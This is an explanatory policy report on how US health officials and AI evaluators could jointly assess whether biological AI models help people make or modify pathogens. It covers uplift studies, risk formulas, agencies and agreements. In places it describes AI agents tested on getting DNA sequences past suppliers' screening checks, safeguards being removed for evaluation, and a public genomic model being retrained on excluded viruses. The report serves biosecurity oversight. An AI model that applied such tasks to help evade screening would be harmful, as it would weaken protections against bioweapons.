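# Joint Review of Biological AI Models by US Health Officials and AI Evaluators

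## What is a joint review, and who would take part?

A joint review of a biological AI model is a proposed procedure in which two groups of government specialists would divide the work of assessing whether the model could help someone make or modify a pathogen, and how much harm would follow if it did. AI evaluators at the Commerce Department, or scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories, would test whether the model can provide that help. Biosecurity staff at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) would judge the harm. HHS and the Commerce Department have published no agreement to review biological models this way, so any account of the procedure is illustrative for now.

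### The models

A biological AI model is an AI model trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences. One example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, released with academic partners in 2025. They trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter in a sequence. A geneticist can use it to estimate whether a mutation will damage a gene or to generate new stretches of DNA, but it can't hold a conversation or explain a laboratory protocol.

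A general-purpose language model learns from text on many subjects and answers in text. One example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai published the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and run it.

Biologists may need to review both language models and biological models, for different reasons. The main worry about a language model is that it could help someone with little training by explaining a method or working out why an experiment keeps failing. A biological model is of little use to that person, but it might help a skilled one by proposing designs that nobody would have reached by hand. Because of this second worry, Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants.

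The two kinds of model are also hard to separate, because a language model that can run software can operate a biological model for a user who doesn't know how. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue for managing AI models, biological design tools and automated laboratories as one interacting system.

### Capability, uplift and hazard

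A capability evaluation is a technical test of what a model can do, or how much it helps a person do something. Uplift is how much better a person does a task when they add an AI system to the tools they already have. A hazard assessment is a judgement of how much harm a biological capability could cause, given the pathogen, the likely users and the available countermeasures.

Measuring uplift takes two groups of people, one using the model and the usual tools and the other using the usual tools alone. If a share *p*₁ of the first group and a share *p*₀ of the second complete a task, the uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. In a hypothetical test where 30 in 100 people succeed with the model and 10 in 100 without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The same uplift matters far more for growing a virus that spreads between people and has no vaccine than for growing a harmless laboratory virus, and the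 hazard assessment is used to distinguish such cases.

One recent example of the tests evaluators build is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the Commerce Department's evaluators, as described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The questions cover dual-use work, meaning work that could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as molecular design and synthesis. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, while the best scored about 67%. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dual-use.

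Scale's research lead described the aim as finding out how much uplift a novice could get from a language model. But a score on a question set measures only the model's capability. To measure uplift, someone would have to observe people attempting the tasks with and without the model. The question format also requires a model that can take questions in English, which Evo 2 cannot. Evaluators would more likely test a model like Evo 2 by comparing its predictions or designs with laboratory measurements, which requires biologists from the start.

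### The health agencies

The natural lead within HHS is the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which handles health emergencies and biodefence. ASPR funds the development of vaccines and treatments against biological threats and manages the national stockpile, so its staff know which pathogens the country could cope with. Under a framework that HHS adopted in 2017, ASPR also convened a group to review proposed experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible or more deadly, before the department funded them. A joint review would need a similar hazard assessment, but of a model instead of an experiment.

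HHS announced in March 2025 that it would move ASPR into the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In August 2025 President Trump was still giving ASPR tasks under its own name, in an executive order on drug ingredients, and it is uncertain whether the transfer has gone through since then. Congress created the post of assistant secretary that heads ASPR in 2006, and a reorganisation can't abolish it, but it can change who supervises the staff and therefore who would have to sign an agreement with another department.

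The other HHS participant would be the Office of Science Policy at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal biomedical research. The office writes and interprets safety rules for work with engineered genetic material and has long experience with research that could be misused. Institutions that take NIH grants accept NIH's conditions, which gives the office leverage over a university laboratory that uses a grant to train a protein model, but little over a company spending its own money.

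A 2024 government-wide federal policy on risky pathogen research encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computational models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy.

Neither ASPR nor the NIH office has a general power to inspect an AI model or stop its release. HHS does have coercive power over pathogens through the select agent programme, which the CDC runs with the Agriculture Department. But that programme regulates who may hold and transfer listed organisms and toxins, so it does not cover model weights.

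### The evaluators at Commerce

The Commerce Department's AI evaluation centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names in three years. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. MeriTalk reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. He presented the change as a turn away from regulation and towards innovation in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

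CAISI's latest change of name followed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order's stated reason, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, is that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". CAISI accordingly became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though CAISI remains the handier abbreviation. The exact date of the renaming is unclear, but NIST had retitled its general AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), by 30 September, and the centre's new name had appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White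 House* by 12 October.

The center's work has changed much less than its name. The mandate on the web page of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center makes voluntary agreements with private developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical weapons as its named concerns. Biological models seem to fall within this mandate. The September order defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which includes machine-based systems, such as Evo 2, that make predictions towards objectives set by people.

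CAISI's mandate is also a looser fit because it centres on commercial systems, while many biological models come from universities and non-profit institutes. The mandate names the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies as partners, but not HHS. The word "including" introduces that list, so CAISI is free to work with HHS but has no instruction to do so.

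CAISI has no power to demand a model and no statute of its own yet. In June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI's chain of command is also shifting. In a November 2026 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), two former officials described a recent request that CAISI report informally to a White House office. The centre also had no permanent director at the time, so an HHS official looking for a counterpart might not know whom to contact.

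### The national laboratories

The Energy Department owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors operate nearly all of them. Several, including Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia and Pacific Northwest, combine biosecurity research with large computers and staff who hold security clearances. They can therefore do classified testing, which is outside CAISI's mandate. They are also the only likely participants with biologists, computing specialists and secure rooms on one site.

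The laboratories aren't regulators. They carry out research that the Energy Department assigns, or that another agency pays for with the department's approval, and they can't oblige a developer to hand over a model. In a joint review a laboratory would work for CAISI or HHS as a commissioned expert, or would supply the secure setting for a test that CAISI had designed. (CAISI already convenes an interagency taskforce on national-security testing, called TRAINS.)

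### A review in five steps

A university group might, for example, train a protein model that predicts how changes to a virus's surface affect the immune system's ability to recognize it. Vaccine designers would want this model, but so might someone trying to evade a vaccine. A joint review of the model would consist of intake, test design, testing, hazard assessment and a decision. No federal law in force appears to require any agency to carry out any of these steps for a biological AI model.

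Intake means that the government learns of the model and gets access to it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was primarily biological sequences. Evo 2 would have crossed the lower threshold. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per unit of training data, that comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, some 22 times the threshold. President Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025.

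Developers now choose whether to submit their models. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. According to Mondaq, developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The framework focuses more on hacking than biology. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) link it to models with advanced cyber capabilities. A protein model that can't write code would therefore probably not qualify.

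HHS and the evaluators would then design the test together. ASPR would identify which model abilities would be dangerous if misused, and CAISI would turn them into scored tasks with a baseline for comparison, such as the software virologists already use. Some of this work already happens and has produced DualChem. NIST's research consortium also has a Chemical and Biological Security Task Group for sharing measurement methods, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. The government chose chemistry as DualChem's subject, so it could presumably ask for a biological counterpart.

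CAISI already tests some models itself. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major AI developers to evaluate models for biosecurity and other risks before release. Those developers' main products are general-purpose language models, and no US agency appears to run a regular testing programme for biological models like Evo 2. CAISI can test models with public weights without anyone's permission, and it assessed GLM-5.2 after Z.ai had released it, but testing at that stage is too late to delay a release.

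HHS would then use the results to assess the hazard. Suppose the university's model predicts immune escape much better than existing software. HHS staff would want to know which viruses this holds for, how much laboratory skill a user would still need, and whether current vaccines could be updated in time. HHS makes such judgements about pathogens and experiments, but it has no announced process for making them about AI models.

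The last step is deciding whether to release the model as it stands, withhold the weights, restrict who may use it, or retrain it without certain data. Today the developer makes that decision. According to Mondaq's summary, Executive Order 14409 expressly authorises no mandatory licence or clearance for new models, though companies may find it costly to stay out of a voluntary scheme. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also leaves the decision with them. They agreed to monitor their own models for biosecurity and other risks and to accept outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The university group in the example has made no such agreement. If its funder attached no conditions, it could publish the weights immediately, whatever HHS and CAISI had concluded.

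## Why separate judging the hazard from testing the model?

A test can show that an AI model does something well without showing that the model puts anyone in more danger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, drew this distinction in August 2026 in *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, its plan for a working group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The plan covers capability evaluations, uplift studies and safeguard evaluations. Safeguard evaluations check whether controls, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, prevent harmful help. According to NTI, none of the three directly measures biological risk.

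To judge risk, an analyst also needs a threat model, which specifies who would misuse the system, how they would get access and what steps would lead to harm. The analyst then needs evidence that the tested ability would make it easier to get past a step where most attempts would fail, or would make the harm worse. A model that scores higher on a test of biological knowledge may add little risk if its user still can't obtain the materials or do the laboratory work.

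*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea in its formula for risk, *N* × *P* × *H*, where *N* is how often people attempt an attack, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *H* is the harm if it does. A model test mostly provides evidence about *P*, and usually about only a few of the steps that determine it. A hazard assessment estimates *H*, which ASPR's staff know far more about than AI evaluators do. Neither group is well placed to estimate *N*, which depends on people's intentions and is more a matter for the intelligence agencies.

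Murray and colleagues turn test scores into risk estimates by asking experts how a given score would change each term. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, and a simulation then combines the answers. They have tried this mainly on cyberattacks, where there are far more past cases to learn from than in biology. They also experimented with using language models in place of the experts, because so few people know both AI and the field at risk. That shortage is probably the best practical reason for a joint review, in which the government brings together people who each know one of the two.

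### Which capabilities are dangerous?

Before anyone can test for a dangerous capability, someone has to say which capabilities are dangerous. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, started from seven categories of risky experiment that US research policy already recognised, and gave examples of AI capabilities that would match each one. The categories cover work that would:

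- make a pathogen or toxin more harmful
- defeat immunity or a vaccine
- defeat treatment or detection
- make the pathogen more stable or transmissible
- change which hosts it infects
- make a population more susceptible
- recreate an extinct or eradicated pathogen

The table below shows one possible way to divide the work on four of these categories. The first column comes from Pannu and colleagues, and the other two are illustrative.

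| Capability | What evaluators could measure | What pathogen experts would have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defeating immunity or a vaccine | Whether the model's predictions match existing laboratory measurements | Whether the altered virus would still spread, and how fast manufacturers could update the vaccine |
| Defeating treatment | Whether the model recognises known cases of drug resistance | Whether doctors would have another drug that works |
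| Increasing transmissibility | Whether the model ranks known variants correctly | Whether a laboratory result says much about spread between people |
| Recreating an extinct pathogen | Whether people with the model do better on harmless stand-in tasks | How much immunity the population has, and what the national stockpile holds |

The second category covers disrupting immunity "without clinical or agricultural justification". No score could replace that judgement, because it depends on why the user wants the prediction. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024), sent to CAISI when it was still called AISI, points out that the same benchmark can show how useful a model is for both vaccine design and misuse.

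The response's main example is ESM3, a protein model. Its developers compared two versions, one of which they had trained without sequences resembling potentially dangerous viral proteins. That version was worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but its performance on other proteins did not suffer too much. An evaluator could run this comparison without knowing any epidemiology, but would need someone who knew the viruses to judge whether the remaining ability was still worrying.

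The published version of *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues) recommends testing for capabilities rather than for knowledge of particular pathogens. Lists of pathogens are easy to follow, but they miss new threats and can make officials complacent. The recommendation affects which HHS staff should take part. The select agent programme works from a list of organisms, so the people who run it have less relevant experience than those who have reviewed proposed experiments, as ASPR's 2017 group did.

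Pannu and colleagues would also start with capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, because an outbreak can keep growing after the first release. They want developers to know in advance which result would trigger which safety measure. But they treat the measurement itself as value-neutral, and say it would be very informative to find that most biological models lack these capabilities. This supports letting evaluators publish a result, or pass it on, without having to decide whether it is alarming.

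### Novices in a laboratory

Two 2026 studies of general-purpose language models show how much interpretation a result can need. There is much less evidence on biological models, and Pannu and colleagues knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of one when they wrote.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the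 samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, a difference of one person, which could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.759).

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results across tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success by a quarter or more than doubled it. The group with models also got further before failing, with a higher share of its members completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

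A tester could fairly report that the trial detected no uplift on its main measure but had little chance of detecting a moderate amount. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish, but far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The tester would also report that the models dated from mid-2025 and that participants had received only four hours of training in using them.

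A health official might care more about the top of the interval. If the capability could contribute to a pandemic, a 2.6-fold increase in success would matter even if unlikely. The official might also worry about the control group, in which five beginners completed the core tasks using only the internet. A hazard assessment has to include that baseline, which uplift leaves out by design.

Another health official could find the same trial reassuring. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and never asked participants to combine them into one project. If most attempts would fail at a step the trial left out, a large improvement on the steps it included would change little. Choosing between these readings requires knowledge of the pathogen and the omitted steps, which more statistical analysis of the 153 participants wouldn't provide.

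### AI agents at a computer

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that can run software and, for some tasks, search the web. The three tasks were to design DNA fragments that a laboratory could join together, to get a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and to write code for a liquid-handling robot. The researchers tested eight models, running each ten times on each task. They also paid biologists to attempt the same tasks, and the biologists spent 175 hours on them in total. The biologists had doctorates or equivalent experience, and at least two years of programming experience.

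On a scale from 0 to 1, the biologists averaged 0.33 on fragment design, 0.22 on the supplier checks and 0.20 on the robot code. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.94, 0.78 and 1.00. Every model beat the median biologist on every task it had a score for. In a follow-up, an older OpenAI model wrote code for a real robot while a person passed back error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts.

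These scores don't conflict with the results of the laboratory trial, though they seem far more worrying. ABC-Bench mostly tests work that an agent can do by writing code, while the trial tested how well beginners could do physical laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies. Liu and colleagues also concede that they may have underestimated the biologists, who would normally use dedicated design software instead of writing a program. Their three tasks cover only some of the steps towards obtaining a hazardous sequence.

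Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the task involving supplier checks, so Liu and colleagues could not score them on it. The refusals are evidence about a safeguard, in NTI's terms, and don't show that the models lack the capability. Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights, seldom refused and scored 0.44, twice the biologists' average.

A safeguard's value depends on how the developer releases the model. Pannu and colleagues describe an earlier genomic model whose developers, like Evo 2's, had left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data. Within a few weeks, other scientists had trained the public model further on such viruses. A tester who had checked only the original version would have reported a limitation that users could remove.

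### Finding the bottleneck

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, break a biological attack into a chain of stages. They estimate the probability of completing each stage, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiply:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

In a hypothetical attack with three stages, an attacker without AI has a 0.5 chance of completing each stage, so the chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If a model raises the chance at each stage to 0.7, the overall chance rises to 0.343.

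Now suppose the third stage is difficult physical work that the model doesn't help with, and the attacker succeeds at it only 5% of the time. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0125 without the model and 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0245 with it. The model now adds 1.2 percentage points instead of nearly 22.

An evaluator who tested only the first two stages would get the same results in both cases. Reporting the change as a ratio wouldn't reveal the difference either, because the third stage cancels out. If the model helps with only the first two stages, it multiplies the overall chance by 1.96 whether the third stage is easy or nearly impossible. A hazard expert has to supply the knowledge that the third stage exists and roughly how hard it is.

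The hazard expert can also tell the evaluators which stage to examine most closely. If a different model didn't help with the first two stages but raised the chance of success at the third from 0.05 to 0.10, the overall chance would be 0.025. That five-point improvement raises the overall chance slightly more than 20-point improvements at both of the other stages would. An evaluator who didn't know which stage was the bottleneck might dismiss the five points as noise.

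A bottleneck may also be easier to pass than it looks, because an attacker may have more than one way around it. If the third stage had two independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The overall chance with the first model would then be about 0.048, almost double the earlier figure. Anterola and colleagues warn that a simple product understates the risk when such alternatives exist. Spotting these alternatives requires knowledge of the field, because the test results wouldn't show them.

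The bottleneck also differs between users. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people acting alone mainly gain information and troubleshooting help, but still lack expertise and practical ability. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment. In the invented example, a skilled team might have a 0.5 chance of succeeding at the third stage, compared with the novice's 0.05. If the model helped the team as much as the novice at the first two stages, it would add 12 percentage points to the team's overall chance, ten times what it adds for the novice. HHS and the evaluators would therefore have to agree on which kind of user to consider before anyone ran a test.

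Nobody has reliable numbers to put into the formula for real biological threats. Successful sophisticated attacks are so rare that Anterola and colleagues put their modern base rate at effectively zero and conclude that the evidence is too limited to set a numerical risk threshold. Tests of AI also concentrate on the early, informational stages, and there are no agreed tests for the physical stages. Yet Anterola and colleagues expect laboratory automation to make some physical stages easier, so a hazard expert's estimate of a bottleneck could go out of date within a few years.

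The practical alternative is often a judgement in words. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) divides an attack into seven steps and subjectively rates whether access to ESM3 could make each one easier, as "likely", "realistic possibility" or "unlikely". It concludes that the model could help with four of the seven. This is a sensible way to organise an opinion, but a count of steps can't show how much the overall danger has changed, because one of the other three steps might still stop nearly everyone.

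### Is the division worth the trouble?

One reason to keep the two judgements apart is that few people have both kinds of expertise. Another is that the judgements go out of date at different times. Evaluators have to repeat a test when a developer releases a new model, while health officials have to reconsider the hazard when a better vaccine or a new variant appears, even if no model has changed. If HHS had already judged how dangerous a certain level of immune-escape prediction would be, CAISI could compare many models with that level without asking HHS for a new assessment each time.

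Hazard experts still need to be involved before the results are in, because deciding what to test involves judging what is dangerous. Hong and colleagues consulted biosecurity, virology and national security experts when designing their trial. Evaluators also need biologists to choose safe substitutes for dangerous experiments, because checking a model's most worrying designs in a laboratory could cause an accident. A substitute that is too easy, or that depends on different skills, would give a precise result that doesn't measure the hazard.

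This is a good objection to always testing before judging, but not to dividing responsibility. When the two agencies design a test together, HHS could specify the users, the path to harm and the threshold for concern, and CAISI could set the procedure and report whatever it finds. Hong and colleagues similarly registered their trial before participants began work, and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. Agreeing on the terms first would make it harder for HHS to move the threshold once it knew whose model had crossed it, or for CAISI to drop an inconvenient task.

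Advance planning wouldn't guarantee a good test. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks in the trial, but only about half that share did. HHS staff would make similar mistakes, so they would need a way to revise the plan openly.

Evaluators could also hire their own biologists. SecureBio, the non-profit behind ABC-Bench, already combines biology with AI testing, and some national laboratories employ specialists in both. A single team would avoid the delay of passing work between departments, and might notice sooner that a surprising score came from a badly designed task.

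Evaluators should probably have their own biologists, if only to understand what HHS is asking for. But a biologist who can design a good test of DNA assembly doesn't necessarily know what ASPR's staff know about vaccines and the national stockpile. ASPR's staff may also have classified information about threats that an unclassified evaluation team can't see. These gaps mean that CAISI needs information from HHS, which it could get by asking, but they don't yet show that HHS should make the judgement.

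A stronger argument for having HHS judge the hazard is that CAISI depends on developers to let it test unreleased models, so it might hesitate to call their products dangerous. HHS doesn't need that access in the same way, but it has its own conflict of interest with university models, because NIH may have funded the research. Neither department is fully independent, but their interests differ enough for each to be a useful check on the other.

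The most serious drawback of dividing the work is that caveats could get lost between the two groups. NTI gives the example of a model's reasoning effort, a setting that can change its score but that evaluators don't always report. A low score can also mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. An HHS official who received only the score might conclude that the model lacked a capability when nobody had tested for it properly.

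One remedy is for the evaluators to take part in the hazard assessment and check how HHS describes their results. A joint review could also borrow an exercise planned by NTI's working group. Participants will apply the same test result to a decision about a model, then identify whether any disagreement is about the evidence, the threat model or the level of risk they would accept. In a joint review, CAISI could resolve a disagreement about the evidence by running another test, while a disagreement about the threat model would go back to HHS.

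## Which joint testing arrangements already exist?

The federal government has several arrangements for testing AI models, and HHS and CAISI both take part in one, the TRAINS taskforce. Most of this testing is of general-purpose language models. Officials could use some of the arrangements to test a biological model, but they have no public instruction to do so.

### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, founded the Testing Risks of AI for National Security taskforce on 20 November 2024 and became its chair. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, members would develop new tests together, carry out joint risk assessments, and red-team models (attack them to find weaknesses). The listed subjects included chemical and biological security, nuclear security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional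 military capabilities.

The founding members came from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Homeland Security Department, the Energy Department and NIH. The Energy Department's version of the announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), lists its ten participating laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River.

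NIH was the only part of HHS involved at the founding. Its scientists could tell CAISI whether a test measures anything that matters to working biologists. ASPR's staff know more about the stockpile and how quickly a manufacturer could change a vaccine, which matter more for a hazard assessment.

ASPR may have joined since, but no public source confirms it. In an update of 4 May 2026, NIST put the membership at more than 10 agencies but did not name the new ones. The 2024 announcement listed six bodies, so at least five have joined if NIST is still counting the same way.

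Little is known about the taskforce's biological work except that biology is within its scope. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory named an applied research psychologist and the leader of its investment in generative AI as its two representatives (PNNL, 2024). The psychologist described the job as evaluating models before release and working out whether people could use them for harm. The two could presumably consult the laboratory's biologists, but the laboratory evidently saw TRAINS as mainly a job for AI specialists.

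CAISI said in May 2026 that evaluators from other agencies may take part in its tests and that they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. An NIH virologist could therefore tell CAISI that a task was too easy or that a score meant less than it seemed to. This feedback is useful, but it falls short of a joint review because CAISI has announced no rule about who judges the hazard or what happens when members disagree.

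### The 2024 memorandum and its repeal

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) set out the most detailed division of this work that the US government has published, but that division is no longer in force. President Biden issued the memorandum on 24 October 2024, less than four weeks before CAISI founded TRAINS. Commerce was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models, the most advanced ones, including for biosecurity. Energy was to lead on nuclear risks, and other agencies were to add classified testing in the fields they knew best.

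The table lists the main biological tasks, as summarised in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024).

| Who | Task | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | Test at least two frontier models before release, including for help with biological weapons | 180 days |
| AI Safety Institute | Issue guidance to developers on measuring such capabilities | 180 days |
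| Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute, consulting Defense | Write a roadmap for classified evaluations of biological threats | 210 days |
| Homeland Security | Supply threat information, interpret test results and advise on reducing the risk | Ongoing |
| Energy | Start a pilot programme with the staff and facilities for classified biological tests | 270 days |
| Defense, HHS, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Science Foundation and others | Support the use of AI for biosecurity, such as screening DNA orders and developing countermeasures | 240 days |
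| National Science Foundation, with HHS and others | Bring universities and journals together on voluntary standards for publishing biological models and data | 180 days |

Biden assigned Homeland Security to interpret the test results, the job closest to a hazard assessment. HHS was to help use AI against biological threats and help write publishing standards, but it had no named role in testing models or interpreting the results. A plausible reason is that the memorandum dealt with deliberate attacks, which Homeland Security already studied. So even Biden's plan differed considerably from the HHS–CAISI review described here.

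Its coverage of biological models was also unclear. The requirement to test two models applied to frontier models, which usually means the most capable general-purpose systems. The roadmap for classified tests covered "advanced AI models", which could have included a model like Evo 2. Otherwise, biological models came up mainly in the publishing standards and in a rule that federal agencies building such models follow the AI Safety Institute's guidance where "appropriate and feasible".

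All the tasks with deadlines were due after President Trump took office in January 2025, the earliest that April. It is unclear how many the agencies completed. The roadmap was meant for the president's national security adviser, so it could exist without the public knowing.

Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The new memorandum calls for standard testing methods, but these are for AI that the national security agencies would use themselves. Its published text does not assign anyone to test models for biological misuse, and it is not addressed to HHS or Commerce. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which could assign such testing.

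The repeal removed the presidential instruction behind TRAINS, though it didn't necessarily end the taskforce. CAISI takes its mandate from the Commerce Secretary, and agencies can cooperate without a memorandum from the president. Still, CAISI's description of the taskforce's role in testing dates from a month before the repeal.

### Energy's agreements with Commerce and HHS

The Energy Department has separate agreements with both of the other departments that would take part in a joint review. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Commerce on AI safety testing in 2024, and the aims included classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks. The repeal of Biden's memorandum wouldn't automatically cancel this agreement, but it is unclear whether the two departments still use it.

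That agreement matched the Department of Energy's role under Biden. *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* said the department would lead nuclear tests, coordinate with other agencies on chemical and biological ones, and supply expertise and facilities. A similar agreement would suit CAISI, which has few places of its own for secret or hazardous work, but it would leave out the HHS staff who know the countermeasures.

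The Department of Energy's agreement with HHS is newer and has a different purpose. In October 2026, the department signed a memorandum of understanding with NIH and Biohub, a philanthropic research organisation, to create open biological data for models that predict how cells respond to interventions. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence*, the department is spending more than $500 million over five years on the underlying cell research, and Biohub is spending $500 million on its own programme. The national laboratories will supply computing and biological expertise, and NIH will supply health data and imaging resources.

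The partners plan to build biological models but have announced nothing about testing them for misuse. Most cell models would probably be harmless, so an elaborate review of each would waste time. But the agreement shows that part of HHS and the national laboratories can already work together on biological AI. A joint review would also be easy to try under this agreement, since the partners will know about their own models long before release.

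### CAISI's agreements with developers

Trump's main policy document on AI, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, kept Commerce at the centre of testing. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security commentary by Melissa Hopkins, summarises its recommendations. The plan recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier systems with developers and with other agencies that have expertise in biological risks. It also recommends that CAISI, the national security agencies and research institutions build tests and keep them up to date. CAISI would hold meetings at least twice a year for federal agencies and researchers to compare methods.

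HHS has relevant expertise, so it could cite the plan to seek a larger part in testing. But the plan names other agencies for recruiting AI researchers: NIST and CAISI, the Energy and Defense departments, and the intelligence agencies.

The plan emphasizes frontier systems, so it is unclear how it applies to biological models. Hopkins thinks that only a very small number of biological models currently deserve a CAISI evaluation. Evo 2 is much smaller than the leading language models, but its training data might give it more worrying biological abilities. She wants CAISI to choose models based on their training data, generality and ability to work with other software, as well as their size, and then approach the developers. CAISI has not announced such a selection process.

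For now, CAISI relies on developers that agree to take part. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These replaced earlier partnerships, which the parties renegotiated to fit the Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary's instructions.

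Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are especially useful in biology, where refusals can hide a capability, as they did for three of the models in ABC-Bench. CAISI could ask for a version that doesn't refuse, measure the capability, and then test the safeguards separately.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so a national laboratory or another TRAINS member would probably handle the classified ones. A biologist with the right clearance could compare a model's answers with classified information about threats, which no public benchmark can include.

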